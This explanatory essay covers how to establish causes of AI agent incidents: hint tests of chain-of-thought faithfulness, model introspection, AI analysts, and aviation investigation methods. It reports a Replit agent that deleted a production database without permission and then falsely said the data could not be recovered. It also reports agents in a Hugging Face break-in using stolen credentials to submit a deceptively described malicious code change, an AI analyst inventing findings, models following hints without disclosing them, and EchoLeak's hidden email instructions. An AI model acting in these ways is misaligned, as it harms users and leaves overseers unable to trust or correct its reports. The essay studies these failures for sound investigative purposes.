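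DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the AI judge that read the transcripts may have been more generous. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also got a much higher figure for R1 than Anthropic had, in a 2026 replication on thirty models. When it switched to an older judge, Claude 3 Opus, the result came close to Anthropic's figure. Nobody had labelled the transcripts by hand, so it is unclear which judge was right.

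Redwood also corrected a claim in Anthropic's published model reports that hint tests no longer worked well because recent Claude models rarely used the hints. Every Claude model Redwood tested still followed them, though less often when they were wrong. All thirty models were more open about wrong hints than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The gap shrank to 19 points when Redwood removed questions the models could sometimes answer without help. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints fairly often and rarely mentioned them.

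For the GPT and Gemini models and the newest Claude models, Redwood could see only a summary of the reasoning, so a hint missing from the summary may still have appeared in the full reasoning. Journalists who quote the "thoughts" of such a model are usually quoting a summary too.

A model's final answer reveals even less than its chain of thought. In Young's study, keywords related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement, but a keyword count can't show that, because a final answer may leave out the hint simply by leaving out most of the reasoning.

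### What silence is worth

Some researchers think people read too much into these tests. According to *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model can fail to mention a hint without being unfaithful, since its computation may not translate cleanly into a step-by-step explanation. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* adds that nobody knows a model's actual reasoning well enough to compare the text with it.

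Both points are fair, but the hint test requires only one known cause, not a full account of the computation. It shows that the text often leaves that cause out, but it doesn't show that the rest of the text is false.

The rates determine how much a reader can learn from silence. Suppose a hint is equally likely to have changed an answer or not, and a model never mentions a hint that had no effect. If the model mentions the hints it uses 25% of the time, the probability that a hint changed the answer, given that the reasoning doesn't mention it, is

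(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.43

so silence has lowered the probability only from 50% to 43%. For a model that mentions 90% of the hints it uses, silence would lower it to 9%. "Nothing in its reasoning mentioned the deadline" may therefore be good evidence about one model and almost worthless for another.

Researchers often assume that a model's chain of thought explains its answer. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

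### When a model has to write its reasoning down

Anthropic's hints were easy to use. A model that sees "the correct answer is A" can choose A without mentioning the hint in its chain of thought. If using a hint requires a long calculation, the model may need to write out the steps there.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested models' written reasoning with maths problems that the models couldn't solve and clues that led to the answer. Some clues were so complicated that the models couldn't use them without written reasoning. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three where the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue.

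METR was using a relaxed standard here. In its invented example, a model receives the clue "7 + 8 * 2" and writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2. There was no dream, so the model has misreported where it got the idea, but it has shown the steps that led to 23. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, they didn't do so reliably, even when the clues were complicated. Someone investigating an incident should likewise expect a model's working to be more trustworthy than its stated reason for it.

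Even a misleading chain of thought can reveal what a model did. METR showed another model, o3, only the problem and the solver's output, including its reasoning, and asked whether the solver had used a clue. o3 flagged 99.3% of the runs with a clue and correctly answered no for 96.2% of those without.

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) repeated a related Google DeepMind experiment on eleven models from six families. All eleven followed simple hints, often without saying so. When using a hint required real computation, most models followed it without disclosing it only about as often as chance would predict. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the harder hints, but it almost always disclosed them. The results don't show whether the other models were unable to work out the harder hints silently or were less willing to follow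 them once they had to reason in writing.

Which tasks are hard also depends on the model. Most of the eleven models needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, but Opus 4.8 hardly needed it. As models improve, they may be able to do more without writing out their reasoning. However, the models often disclosed hints they could have used without mentioning them. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made this a habit, and they warn that developers could destroy it by training models against a monitor that reads their reasoning.

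A break-in that takes dozens of steps, like the one at Hugging Face, is therefore more likely to leave useful reasoning than a single careless command. Some of that reasoning may still have played no part in the model's decisions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a study in which models kept writing out reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

### Can a model look inside itself?

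People are not very good at explaining themselves either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that could not have been the real causes. In the best-known experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. They said they chose it for its quality, and when the researchers asked whether position had mattered, almost all said no.

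Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explaining their own behavior rely on common beliefs about what causes what, much as an observer would. This suggests testing an AI model's explanation of its behavior by asking a second model to explain the same behavior from the transcript. If the second model gives the same explanation, the first needn't have relied on special access to itself.

There is some evidence that models do have such access. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used a method called concept injection. He found the pattern of activations that represents a concept, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. As with a planted hint, the researcher knows the cause and can compare it with the model's report. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in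 the study, detected and named the concept in only about 20% of trials at the best setting, but that is far more often than lucky guesses among so many possible concepts would produce.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that other results are mixed. In one study, a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations seemed to use information that wasn't available from its behaviour alone. In another, models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

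Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models shouldn't be able to pass a proper test of introspection by using clues in the input. In one earlier experiment, models seemed able to report on their hidden states, but simple classifiers that saw only the input did equally well. In another, models seemed to detect tampering with their activations, but they couldn't reliably tell this from manipulation of the input text, so they may have noticed that something was odd without knowing what.

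*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) avoids one of these problems by changing the model's hidden states but not the visible text. The changes affected the model's reports, which supports a causal link between the hidden states and the reports.

So models probably have some limited self-knowledge. But most of these experiments concern a state that is present when the model answers. Noticing an injected concept is different from knowing why one ran a command an hour ago, and nobody has shown that a 20% success rate at noticing concepts carries over to explaining past actions. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) make a similar distinction. They accept a model's correct estimate of its own sampling temperature as a minimal case of introspection, but not its description of how it wrote a creative text.

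Training may make a model's after-the-fact accounts more useful. Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior* quotes a report that OpenAI has trained a model to write a "confession" after a task, and that the model admits to bad behaviour most of the time. Such a confession could help investigators decide where to look in the logs, even if the model can't identify why it misbehaved.

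### "I panicked"

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no changes without permission. On July 18 he announced that it had deleted the production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

Lemkin posted screenshots of the agent's explanation. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* gives the fullest wording. The agent wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission "because I panicked when I saw the database appeared empty". It also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data.

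| What the agent wrote | Evidence from elsewhere | Status |
|---|---|---|
| It had deleted the production data | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it | True |
| Nobody could recover the data | Lemkin tried the rollback function and it worked | False |
| It had panicked | None | Untested |

SaaStr later wrote that the false statement had nearly prevented the recovery. Lemkin called it a lie, but SaaStr's account also offers a more ordinary explanation, that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation about backups. A model without the facts can give a confident wrong answer without intending to deceive. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described the rollback function, so Lemkin could have checked.

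"Panicked" is harder to assess. The message itself contains a rival explanation, mistaken belief, because an agent that believes a database is empty may see no harm in a command that overwrites it. The order of events is also unclear. Either something else had removed the data before the command ran, or something made the database look empty when it wasn't. The database logs might settle this, but Lemkin didn't publish the full sequence of events or his exact prompts. He had also used both Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the project, so the model that wrote the explanation may not have been the one that ran the command.

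The conversation may also have encouraged a dramatic answer. Lemkin asked the agent to rate the severity of what it had done on a 100-point scale, and it answered 95. When he pressed it for reasons, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. An employee who had just destroyed a customer's data might write much the same, and models learn from a lot of human writing.

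There is better evidence that Replit's database setup contributed to the loss. Replit used a single database for previewing, testing and live data, so a mistake made during development could reach live records. Masad responded by separating the databases, which should prevent this kind of loss regardless of why the model acted as it did.

News outlets reported the agent's words differently. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) referred carefully to "what appear to be Replit messages" and reported that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) wrote that the agent "admitted" to panicking, a verb that implies the statement is true. SFist's headline (2025) presented the panic as fact.

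The false claim that the data could not be recovered also persisted. Analytics India Magazine reported that "the AI's own logs confirmed the irreversible deletion", but the deletion was reversible, and the "logs" seem to have been the agent's chat messages. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, still describes "permanent data loss". It also says the agent fabricated data to cover up the error, but in The Register's account Lemkin was complaining about fake data before the deletion.

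### How to quote a model about itself

A quotation establishes that the model wrote those words, provided the transcript is genuine. Anything further needs support from outside the text.

| Text | What it suggests | What would corroborate it |
|---|---|---|
| A plan in the reasoning, followed by the act | The plan helped to cause the act | The act becomes rarer when researchers remove the plan and let the model continue |
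| Reasoning that doesn't mention some factor | Little, if the model could use the factor silently | The act is as common in reruns without the factor |
| A later statement about what the agent did | Where to look | Logs, files or a working backup |
| A later statement about why it did it | A hypothesis | The act becomes rarer in reruns without the stated cause |

Writers should say that a model "wrote" something, rather than that it "admitted", "confirmed" or "revealed" it. They should say whether the text came before or after the act, and include the question that prompted it, if there was one. Readers also need to know whether the text is a summary and whether a different model may have written it. Writers should check any factual statements in the text before publication, especially when someone might act on them, as Lemkin nearly did by giving up on his data.

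An investigator with the full transcript can also ask for the explanation again, using more neutral wording in several fresh copies of the conversation. If the explanation is that the agent "panicked" when an angry user asks, but that it "followed the usual procedure" when a calm one does, the way the question is asked is affecting the answer. Consistent answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model can repeat the same plausible guess.

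A careful description of the Replit case would be: "When asked afterwards why it had run the command, the agent wrote that it had 'panicked'. Nobody has been able to check that explanation. The agent also wrote that the data was unrecoverable, which was false."

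## Can AI systems be trusted to find the causes for us?

To check an explanation against the record, somebody has to read the record, and some records are now too long for people to read. In the summer of 2026, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face break-in. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if each transcript were only one million tokens long, a person reading eight hours every working day would need more than thirty years to read them all. So the team gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

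A causal claim based on an AI's reading of the evidence needs more to go right than one based on a person's reading. The AI must have found the relevant passages, described them correctly and not missed others that suggest a different cause. A reader who sees only the claim can't tell whether a person read those passages.

### Testing causes by editing the prompt

AI investigators are most useful when they can run experiments. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that finds odd behaviour in AI models and tries to explain it. In its main tests, CHIVE gave each model 4,714 prompts, most from real chatbot conversations, and collected 30 responses to each. An AI investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, picked out unexpected behaviour that occurred in at least 30% of the responses. It then proposed causes and tested them by editing the prompt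 and collecting 30 new responses. Another model counted how often the behaviour occurred, using a yes-or-no question fixed in advance so that the investigator couldn't change the definition. A typical investigation took 10 to 15 experiments and cost about $2.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function picks a random whole number from 0 to one less than `max`, then adds `min`. `randomNum(10, 2)` therefore returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that it returns 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, Gemma got it wrong in only one. The names don't affect what the function does, so they must have misled the model.

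The investigator also tried other edits:

| Change to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Parameters renamed `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Parameters renamed `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
| Model asked to find bugs | 43% |

The investigator's report concluded that names suggesting limits cause the error, and these results support that well. The report also listed some explanations as "refuted". One was that the rest of the script had confused Gemma, and the 93% figure does rule that out. Another was that Gemma had avoided pointing out a bug to stay helpful. The report rejected this because the error persisted in 43% of responses when the prompt asked for bugs. But asking for bugs halved the error rate, so "refuted" is too strong. Gemma may have been reluctant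 to criticise the code, or it may have read more carefully when asked to look for mistakes.

Karvonen and colleagues found such explanations often compelling, but expected many to be partly wrong or to leave out important causes, so they used only the measured results of the edits as ground truth. They turned these results into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it had changed it by 15 or less, and left out everything in between.

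Leaving out mid-sized changes reduces the effect of chance. With 30 responses before an edit and 30 after, random variation can shift the measured difference by about 25 points either way when the rates are near 50%. A measured change of 50 points is therefore very unlikely to be luck. An edit with a measured change of 15 points could still have a real effect, so "false" here means that the edit had no large effect in the test. The team also had an agent redo each edit from scratch, and dropped the roughly 10% of claims that failed to reproduce.

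### Judging a cause without testing it

Karvonen and colleagues then asked whether an AI could predict these results from the original conversation alone. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 1,294 claims about Gemma and correctly classified 73% of the true claims and 74% of the false ones, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro performed similarly. Each of the three models had a 79% to 82% chance of rating a random true claim above a random false one. The team didn't test people on the same claims, so it is unclear whether a careful human reader would do better.

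A leading model that only read transcripts was wrong about the effect of a proposed cause roughly one time in four. The test was easier than real investigations because it left out moderate effects and most of the behaviours with vague causes. But the false claims were all ideas that the investigator had thought worth testing, which made the test harder than it might have been.

The team gave the predictor three kinds of tools that read Gemma's activations, and none helped. One misled the predictor when Gemma had to look up goals on the streaming site Twitch. The user hadn't named a channel, and Gemma chose "xqc", which was the default value of a setting elsewhere in the prompt. Changing the default eliminated the behaviour. But "xqc" also belongs to a well-known streamer, and the tool's output mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor inferred that Gemma had picked a celebrity. It gave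 the default value a probability of 0.56 as the cause without the tool and 0.32 with it.

The tools usually described both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but rarely a causal link between them. When the team checked one tool's output for 479 true claims, it found the link stated explicitly for only three. Anthropic uses similar tools in its published reports on new models, for example to support statements that a model "viewed" a rule-breaking shortcut as legitimate. Such a statement is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently if it had thought the shortcut was forbidden. Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only "suggestive evidence" until the tools improve.

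AI models seem to be better at suggesting causes than at choosing between them. One team took four published cases where researchers had used one of these tools to find a cause, such as faulty training data that made a model answer an English prompt in Russian. The team described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked each for five possible causes, ten times per case. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. A plausible cause from an AI is therefore easy to get and shouldn't count for much until somebody tests it.

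### Finding the cause in a long log

When investigators can't rerun what happened, they have to look for the cause in the log. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how well AI models do this for agents that failed a task. They define the root cause as the first point where the run departed from a correct one, and they also ask whether the model, the harness, the surroundings or the scorer was at fault. They found that an AI judge tends to settle on a plausible failure before it has read all the evidence.

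In one run, an agent had to put an event in a calendar, email a friend about it and reschedule if the friend couldn't come. The agent waited for a notification, received none and stopped. The judge first read only the agent's transcript. Because the agent's 180-second wait had ended after about three seconds of real time, the judge blamed the agent for giving up too soon. It later opened a configuration file and a console log and found that the test ran on a simulated clock, the agent had waited the full 180 seconds on that clock, and the test environment had failed to deliver anything. The judge then correctly blamed the environment.

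Raj and colleagues tried to produce more corrections like this with a method they call Continual Search. After the judge's first answer, they send three more prompts telling it to challenge that answer and look for evidence it hasn't read. For comparison, they tried only telling the judge to reconsider. The table gives the results for Opus 4.8 on five collections of failed runs. Each collection has its own scoring system, from 0 to 1, so scores are comparable only within a row.

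| Collection | Median log length (tokens) | First answer | Told to reconsider | Told to keep searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix | 286,000 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 |
| TRAIL | 100,000 | 0.482 | 0.488 | 0.543 |
| TELBench | 39,000 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.152 |
| AgentRx | 7,200 | 0.414 | 0.379 | 0.379 |
| Who&When | 2,400 | 0.373 | 0.349 | 0.349 |

The gain on MegaRCA-Mix is the largest, but that collection has only 50 runs. GPT-5.5 also improved there, from 0.356 to 0.569, but it reached the same score when told to reconsider. The TRAIL result is more reliable because it comes from 148 runs and Continual Search beat reconsidering in all four repetitions. On TELBench, Opus went from 3 right answers out of 33 to 5, which is still very poor.

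The extra prompts made results worse on the two collections with short logs. The judge had usually read the whole log before its first answer, so challenging it further mostly pushed it to change that answer, sometimes from right to wrong. The method also did not improve results on the longest third of the logs in MegaRCA-Mix and TELBench. This is a concern for incident investigators, whose transcripts can be even longer.

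Combining several answers didn't help either. On TRAIL, a majority vote among four answers from Opus scored 0.430, lower than its single answer, and a panel of four different models scored 0.431. Models that miss the same file can all give the same wrong cause, so agreement among them is weak evidence.

Diagnosing a failure too quickly can also lead to blaming the agent unfairly. In some MegaRCA-Mix runs, the benchmark was at fault, for instance because the scorer required something that wasn't in the instructions. Opus recognised 5% of these cases in its first answer and 50% after one more turn. A report based on the first answers would have attributed nearly all of these failures to something else.

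All these scores measure agreement with human annotators. Nobody tested the supposed root cause, as CHIVE's investigator would have, by correcting it and rerunning the task to see whether the agent succeeded. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that people also find it difficult to label such long logs reliably.

### METR's AI analysts

METR's team had the same problem with far more material. Its analysts were GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed groups of other agents and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided for free.

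The analysts made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that it had made up. On an early visit, an analyst tried to identify the writers of 15 messages about the attack and found three. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and identified the writers of six of the messages.

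The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked another analyst to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem because the agent had approval from "the board", which was actually the other agents on the message board where they were coordinating the attack.

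This kind of mistake is especially harmful to explanations of motive. An analyst that takes the agent's side is likely to report the agent's stated reasons as its real ones, and a person who reads only the analyst's summary may not notice. METR worried that its picture of the agents might be too charitable, or might exaggerate how skilled and coordinated they were. It also couldn't rule out deliberate deception, because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that took part in the attack. The researchers didn't notice any lies, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed them.

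METR's researchers tried to check the AI analysts' work by hand, but the excerpts were hard to understand without a lot of context. They write that they had to defer to the analysts "to a substantial extent". They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But no human team could have done a similar investigation in six days, so without the AI most of the record would have gone unread.

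How much to trust an analyst's findings depends on the kind of claim. A person can look up whether an agent sent a certain message, but an analyst's account of *why* hundreds of agents acted is much harder to check. METR's breakdown of the agents' reasons for joining the attack relies on an analyst's labels, which the researchers say they had no time to inspect in detail.

By contrast, METR measured the accuracy of its timeline. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent had seen a clock. To test this method, it hid known times and estimated them from neighbouring ones. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was around 12 seconds, though the worst was about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions for comparison. METR points out that the hidden-time test favoured stretches with many known times, so the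 estimates may be less accurate where known times are sparse.

### When AI writes the summary

An AI summary can overstate the conclusions of even a careful analysis. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions broader than those in the original, such as "the treatment is effective" where the text said "the treatment was effective in this group". DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in human-written ones.

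Newer models in the study tended to do worse than older ones. All of them are now well out of date, so the percentages may not apply to current models, but a writer can easily check a summary for the same overgeneralisation. For example, summarising METR's early-2025 trial as "AI slows programmers down" omits which programmers took part, when, and what kind of work they did. If the abstract already generalises too far, a summary of it may go further still.

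### Working safeguards

An investigator should ask the AI for a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, before anyone checks the result. If the rest of the script had caused Gemma's errors, showing it the function alone should have reduced them, but it didn't. When a rerun is impossible, the prediction can be about a file nobody has opened yet. In the calendar case, if the agent had given up too soon, the console log should have shown an unfinished wait, but it showed a complete one.

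Each claim also needs a reference to the exact place in the record, so that a person can read the passage in context. This catches invented evidence, but to find evidence the AI overlooked, the investigator needs a list of the files it opened. On MegaRCA-Mix, Opus had looked at 70.5% of the key material before its first answer and 98.5% by the end of Continual Search.

People should then check a random sample by hand. A simple script should draw the sample, because an AI analyst may choose examples that fit its explanation. METR took a random sample of 100 messages to test whether its transcripts were complete, but an AI analyst traced them. It probably identified the writer in 99 cases and found the exact action in 93. A person could have checked some of these.

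The sample should include transcripts that the AI did *not* flag. Suppose an AI flags 100 of 1,300 transcripts for deception. A person checks 25 of the flagged ones and agrees with 20, then checks 100 of the others and finds 2 that the AI missed. The estimated total is

100 × 0.80 + 1,200 × 0.02 = 80 + 24 = 104

so the misses roughly cancel out the false alarms. But 2 out of 100 is a rough estimate, and the true number of misses could be anywhere from about 3 to 84. Somebody who checked only the flagged transcripts would have reported 80 and never known about the rest. A clean sample can mislead too, since finding no errors in 30 checks is still compatible with an error rate of almost 10%.

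Finally, the report should publish the error rate next to the claim it affects, and give separate rates for different kinds of claim. An analyst may be very reliable about which command an agent ran and much less reliable about why. Here is an invented example: "An AI model labelled the agents' stated reasons in all 1,300 transcripts. Two researchers checked 100 labels chosen at random and disagreed with 12. Nobody tested whether the stated reasons were the real ones."

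## How are the causes of a single incident established?

An incident happens only once, so investigators cannot compare it with otherwise identical cases in which one factor was different. Instead, they reconstruct the sequence of events, list possible explanations, and look for records that fit one explanation better than the others. Aircraft accident investigators have done this for decades, and several proposals for investigating AI incidents borrow from their methods.

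### How aviation does it

Most countries investigate air accidents under Annex 13, a set of standards from the United Nations' International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The final report has four parts: factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations (IATA, *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance*, 2026).

ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2020) sets out the rules for keeping these parts separate. The factual part records all the relevant facts, including conflicting evidence. The analysis tests possible explanations against those facts and may not add new facts. Investigators must say why they reject an explanation, and if a suggestion is only an opinion, they must label it as one. The conclusions must keep the certainty of the analysis, so a factor described as "likely" in the analysis can't be presented as a definite cause in the conclusions.

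When a report separates facts from conclusions, a reader who doubts the conclusions can go back to the facts and reason differently. In a report on an AI incident, "the agent opened the company's policy and sent the file a minute later" would belong with the facts, while any claim about whether the agent understood the policy would belong with the conclusions.

Investigators can't repeat the accident, but they can run flight tests, use simulators and model the aircraft's performance on a computer. When a plane runs off the end of a wet runway, for example, they can estimate whether it would have stopped if it had landed more slowly. This counterfactual estimate is only as good as their knowledge of how such aircraft behave.

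These investigations are slow. ICAO wants the final report within twelve months if possible, but it cites a review of 1,157 fatal accidents between 1990 and 2016 in which 25% of the published final reports came out within a year and 65% within two. If an accident draws a lot of public attention, investigators should also publish a preliminary report within 30 days, with the established facts and the progress of the investigation.

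In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident and determines its "probable cause". The staff draft the report, and the board's five members vote on the probable cause, according to NTSB (2024). The federal regulation reproduced in PocketLaw's *Nature of investigation* allows an accident to have "one or more probable causes".

The same regulation, in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*, states that the NTSB does not investigate to determine anyone's rights, liability or blame. A separate law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. One reason for this separation is that a pilot or mechanic who expects punishment has less reason to tell investigators the truth. Another is that finding who failed in a duty, as a court does, may not reveal the best way to prevent the next accident, which may have nothing to do with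 the person who made the mistake.

ICAO shows how this affects wording with an invented example of a landing on a flooded runway. One version lists "the flight crew's mismanagement of the aircraft's airspeed" as a cause. ICAO prefers to say that the aircraft crossed the start of the runway 16 knots above its reference speed. This wording is less accusatory and more exact, because someone can check it against the flight recorder. But ICAO also tells investigators not to omit a cause just because readers might infer blame from it.

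Australia has the most precise test for including a factor. Under the definition in ATSB's *Investigation report terminology*, from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, a factor contributed if one of these things is true:

- without it, the accident would probably not have happened
- without it, the harm would probably not have occurred or would have been less serious
- without it, another contributing factor would probably not have existed

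The ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* defines "probably" as more than 66% likely. This is stricter than the civil court standard of more than 50%, according to Flight Safety Foundation (2008).

The first condition concerns something close to the probability of necessity, so the invented prompt line in the opening section, with a probability of at least 0.75, would meet it. The third allows investigators to work backwards one link at a time, for example from a pilot's mistake to the training and then to the airline's budget. Each link makes the whole chain less likely, so a factor can pass the Australian test even though it probably didn't lead to the accident in the way described.

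### The case against a single root cause

Richard Cook, an American anaesthetist who studied accidents, made the best-known case against naming a single root cause in a short 1998 essay, "How Complex Systems Fail". Hospitals, airlines and power stations have many layers of defence, so a disaster usually takes several failures at once, each necessary but none enough by itself. Cook therefore called it "fundamentally wrong" to single out one of them as the root cause, and thought people do it because they need something specific to blame.

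Cook also pointed out that complex systems always contain flaws, even on days when nothing goes wrong. So an investigator who finds three flaws after an accident may not have learned why it happened, because all three may have been there all year. Cook's essay lists claims drawn from experience and gives no data. But ICAO's *Conclusions in Final Reports* (2008) describes accidents in much the same way, as several factors coming together, each necessary but not sufficient.

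In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that several changes to training had each looked beneficial but may together have caused the flattery. If that is right, an investigator looking for a single bad change wouldn't find one.

In the popular "five whys" method, an investigator looks for a root cause by asking why the problem happened, then why *that* happened, and so on, five times. In a 2017 article, the patient safety researcher Alan Card examined a story that trainers often use to teach it. In the story, the Washington Monument was crumbling because of frequent washing, which was needed because of bird droppings. The birds came for the spiders, the spiders for the insects, and the insects for the lights, so the solution was to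 turn the lights on later. Card noted that the real building was the Lincoln Memorial and that the new lighting hours didn't last.

His main objection was that the method itself follows a single path, although each "why" may have several answers, and assumes that the last answer is the best place to intervene. Someone could have asked why the cleaners used so much water, or why the stone was vulnerable to it, and found a different root cause. Two careful people can therefore apply the five whys to the same incident and reach different answers that are both true.

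The investigator's assumptions also influence the result. In 2009 Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel studied eight Swedish accident investigation manuals and summed up the problem as "what you look for is what you find". Every manual rests on an idea of how accidents happen. If a manual has a detailed checklist for operator error and half a page on management, investigators will probably find a lot of operator error. Similarly, a company that employs many prompt engineers may tend to trace AI incidents to faults in prompts.

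Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method that tries to avoid these problems. It treats an accident as a failure of control. Investigators first write down the hazard and the rules that should have prevented it, then draw a diagram of the people and systems responsible for enforcing those rules, from the operator up to the regulator. For each one, they ask what it was supposed to do, what information about the situation it acted on, and why its action seemed reasonable at the time. If an AI agent leaked a file, the investigation would cover the agent, the mail system, the employee who gave the instruction, the security team that set the permissions and the developer that trained the model.

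The method finds causes that a single causal chain would miss. But it can produce dozens of factors, and drawing a factor on a diagram doesn't show that it made a difference. Each factor still needs a counterfactual test.

### Why a report still has to choose

The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) wants air accident reports to stop using the word "causes". Its *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) complains that journalists often read only the paragraph with that heading, and that the public then thinks a few easily avoided errors explain the accident. IFALPA prefers "contributing factors", meaning things whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. Investigators in some countries, including Australia, Brazil and New Zealand, don't use "causes".

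When ICAO discussed this in 2008, some countries supported the change, while others wanted to keep "causes" because they thought that establishing a cause guides prevention. They also warned that if the official report named no cause, other interested parties would supply their own, which might be wrong. ICAO let each country choose whether its reports list causes, contributing factors or both (ICAO, 2008). Ranking them is also optional.

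The warning seems right, especially for AI incidents, which many people are ready to explain before the facts are known. A list of fifteen unranked factors also makes it easy for a company to fix only the cheapest two. But "mattered most" can mean different things. A factor may have raised the probability of this incident more than any other and still be unlikely to recur. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques* separates the causal factors of an individual incident from the root causes that threaten future safety. A report can name one or more root causes in that sense, as long as the writer explains that they are ranked by their importance for prevention.

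### What to look for in an AI incident

Ezell and colleagues adapt this tradition to AI agents. They sort possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors are present whatever the agent is working on, while contextual factors come from the particular task and its surroundings. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted. Calling them "cognitive" does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

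| Kind of factor | Examples | Records that help identify it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Misleading feedback in training, a bad system prompt, a fault in the harness | System prompt, harness logs, documentation, record of recent changes |
| Contextual | An unclear request, a tool with too much access, hidden instructions on a web page | User's prompt, outside text the agent read, the tool's version, state and errors |
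| Cognitive | Overlooking a warning, misunderstanding a request | The agent's written reasoning, responses and actions |

The agent's reasoning and actions are the main evidence in the log for cognitive errors, though they can also help with the other two kinds. A model's written reasoning often leaves out things that influenced the model, so it is usually easier to show that a tool returned the wrong data than that the agent misunderstood the data.

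Investigators can use the categories to form hypotheses about causes, and the categories overlap on purpose. Suppose a web page contains hidden text that makes an agent send a user's data to a stranger. The hidden text is a contextual factor, and the harness's failure to filter it is a system factor. Removing the text or filtering it out might have prevented the leak, and different people can do each.

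The team's main example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that security researchers reported in 2025. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. The public accounts show that the instructions got past the product's defences, but not whether Copilot treated them as a request from its user or identified them as suspicious and followed them anyway. The two explanations need different fixes, and deciding between them would require the exact email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning.

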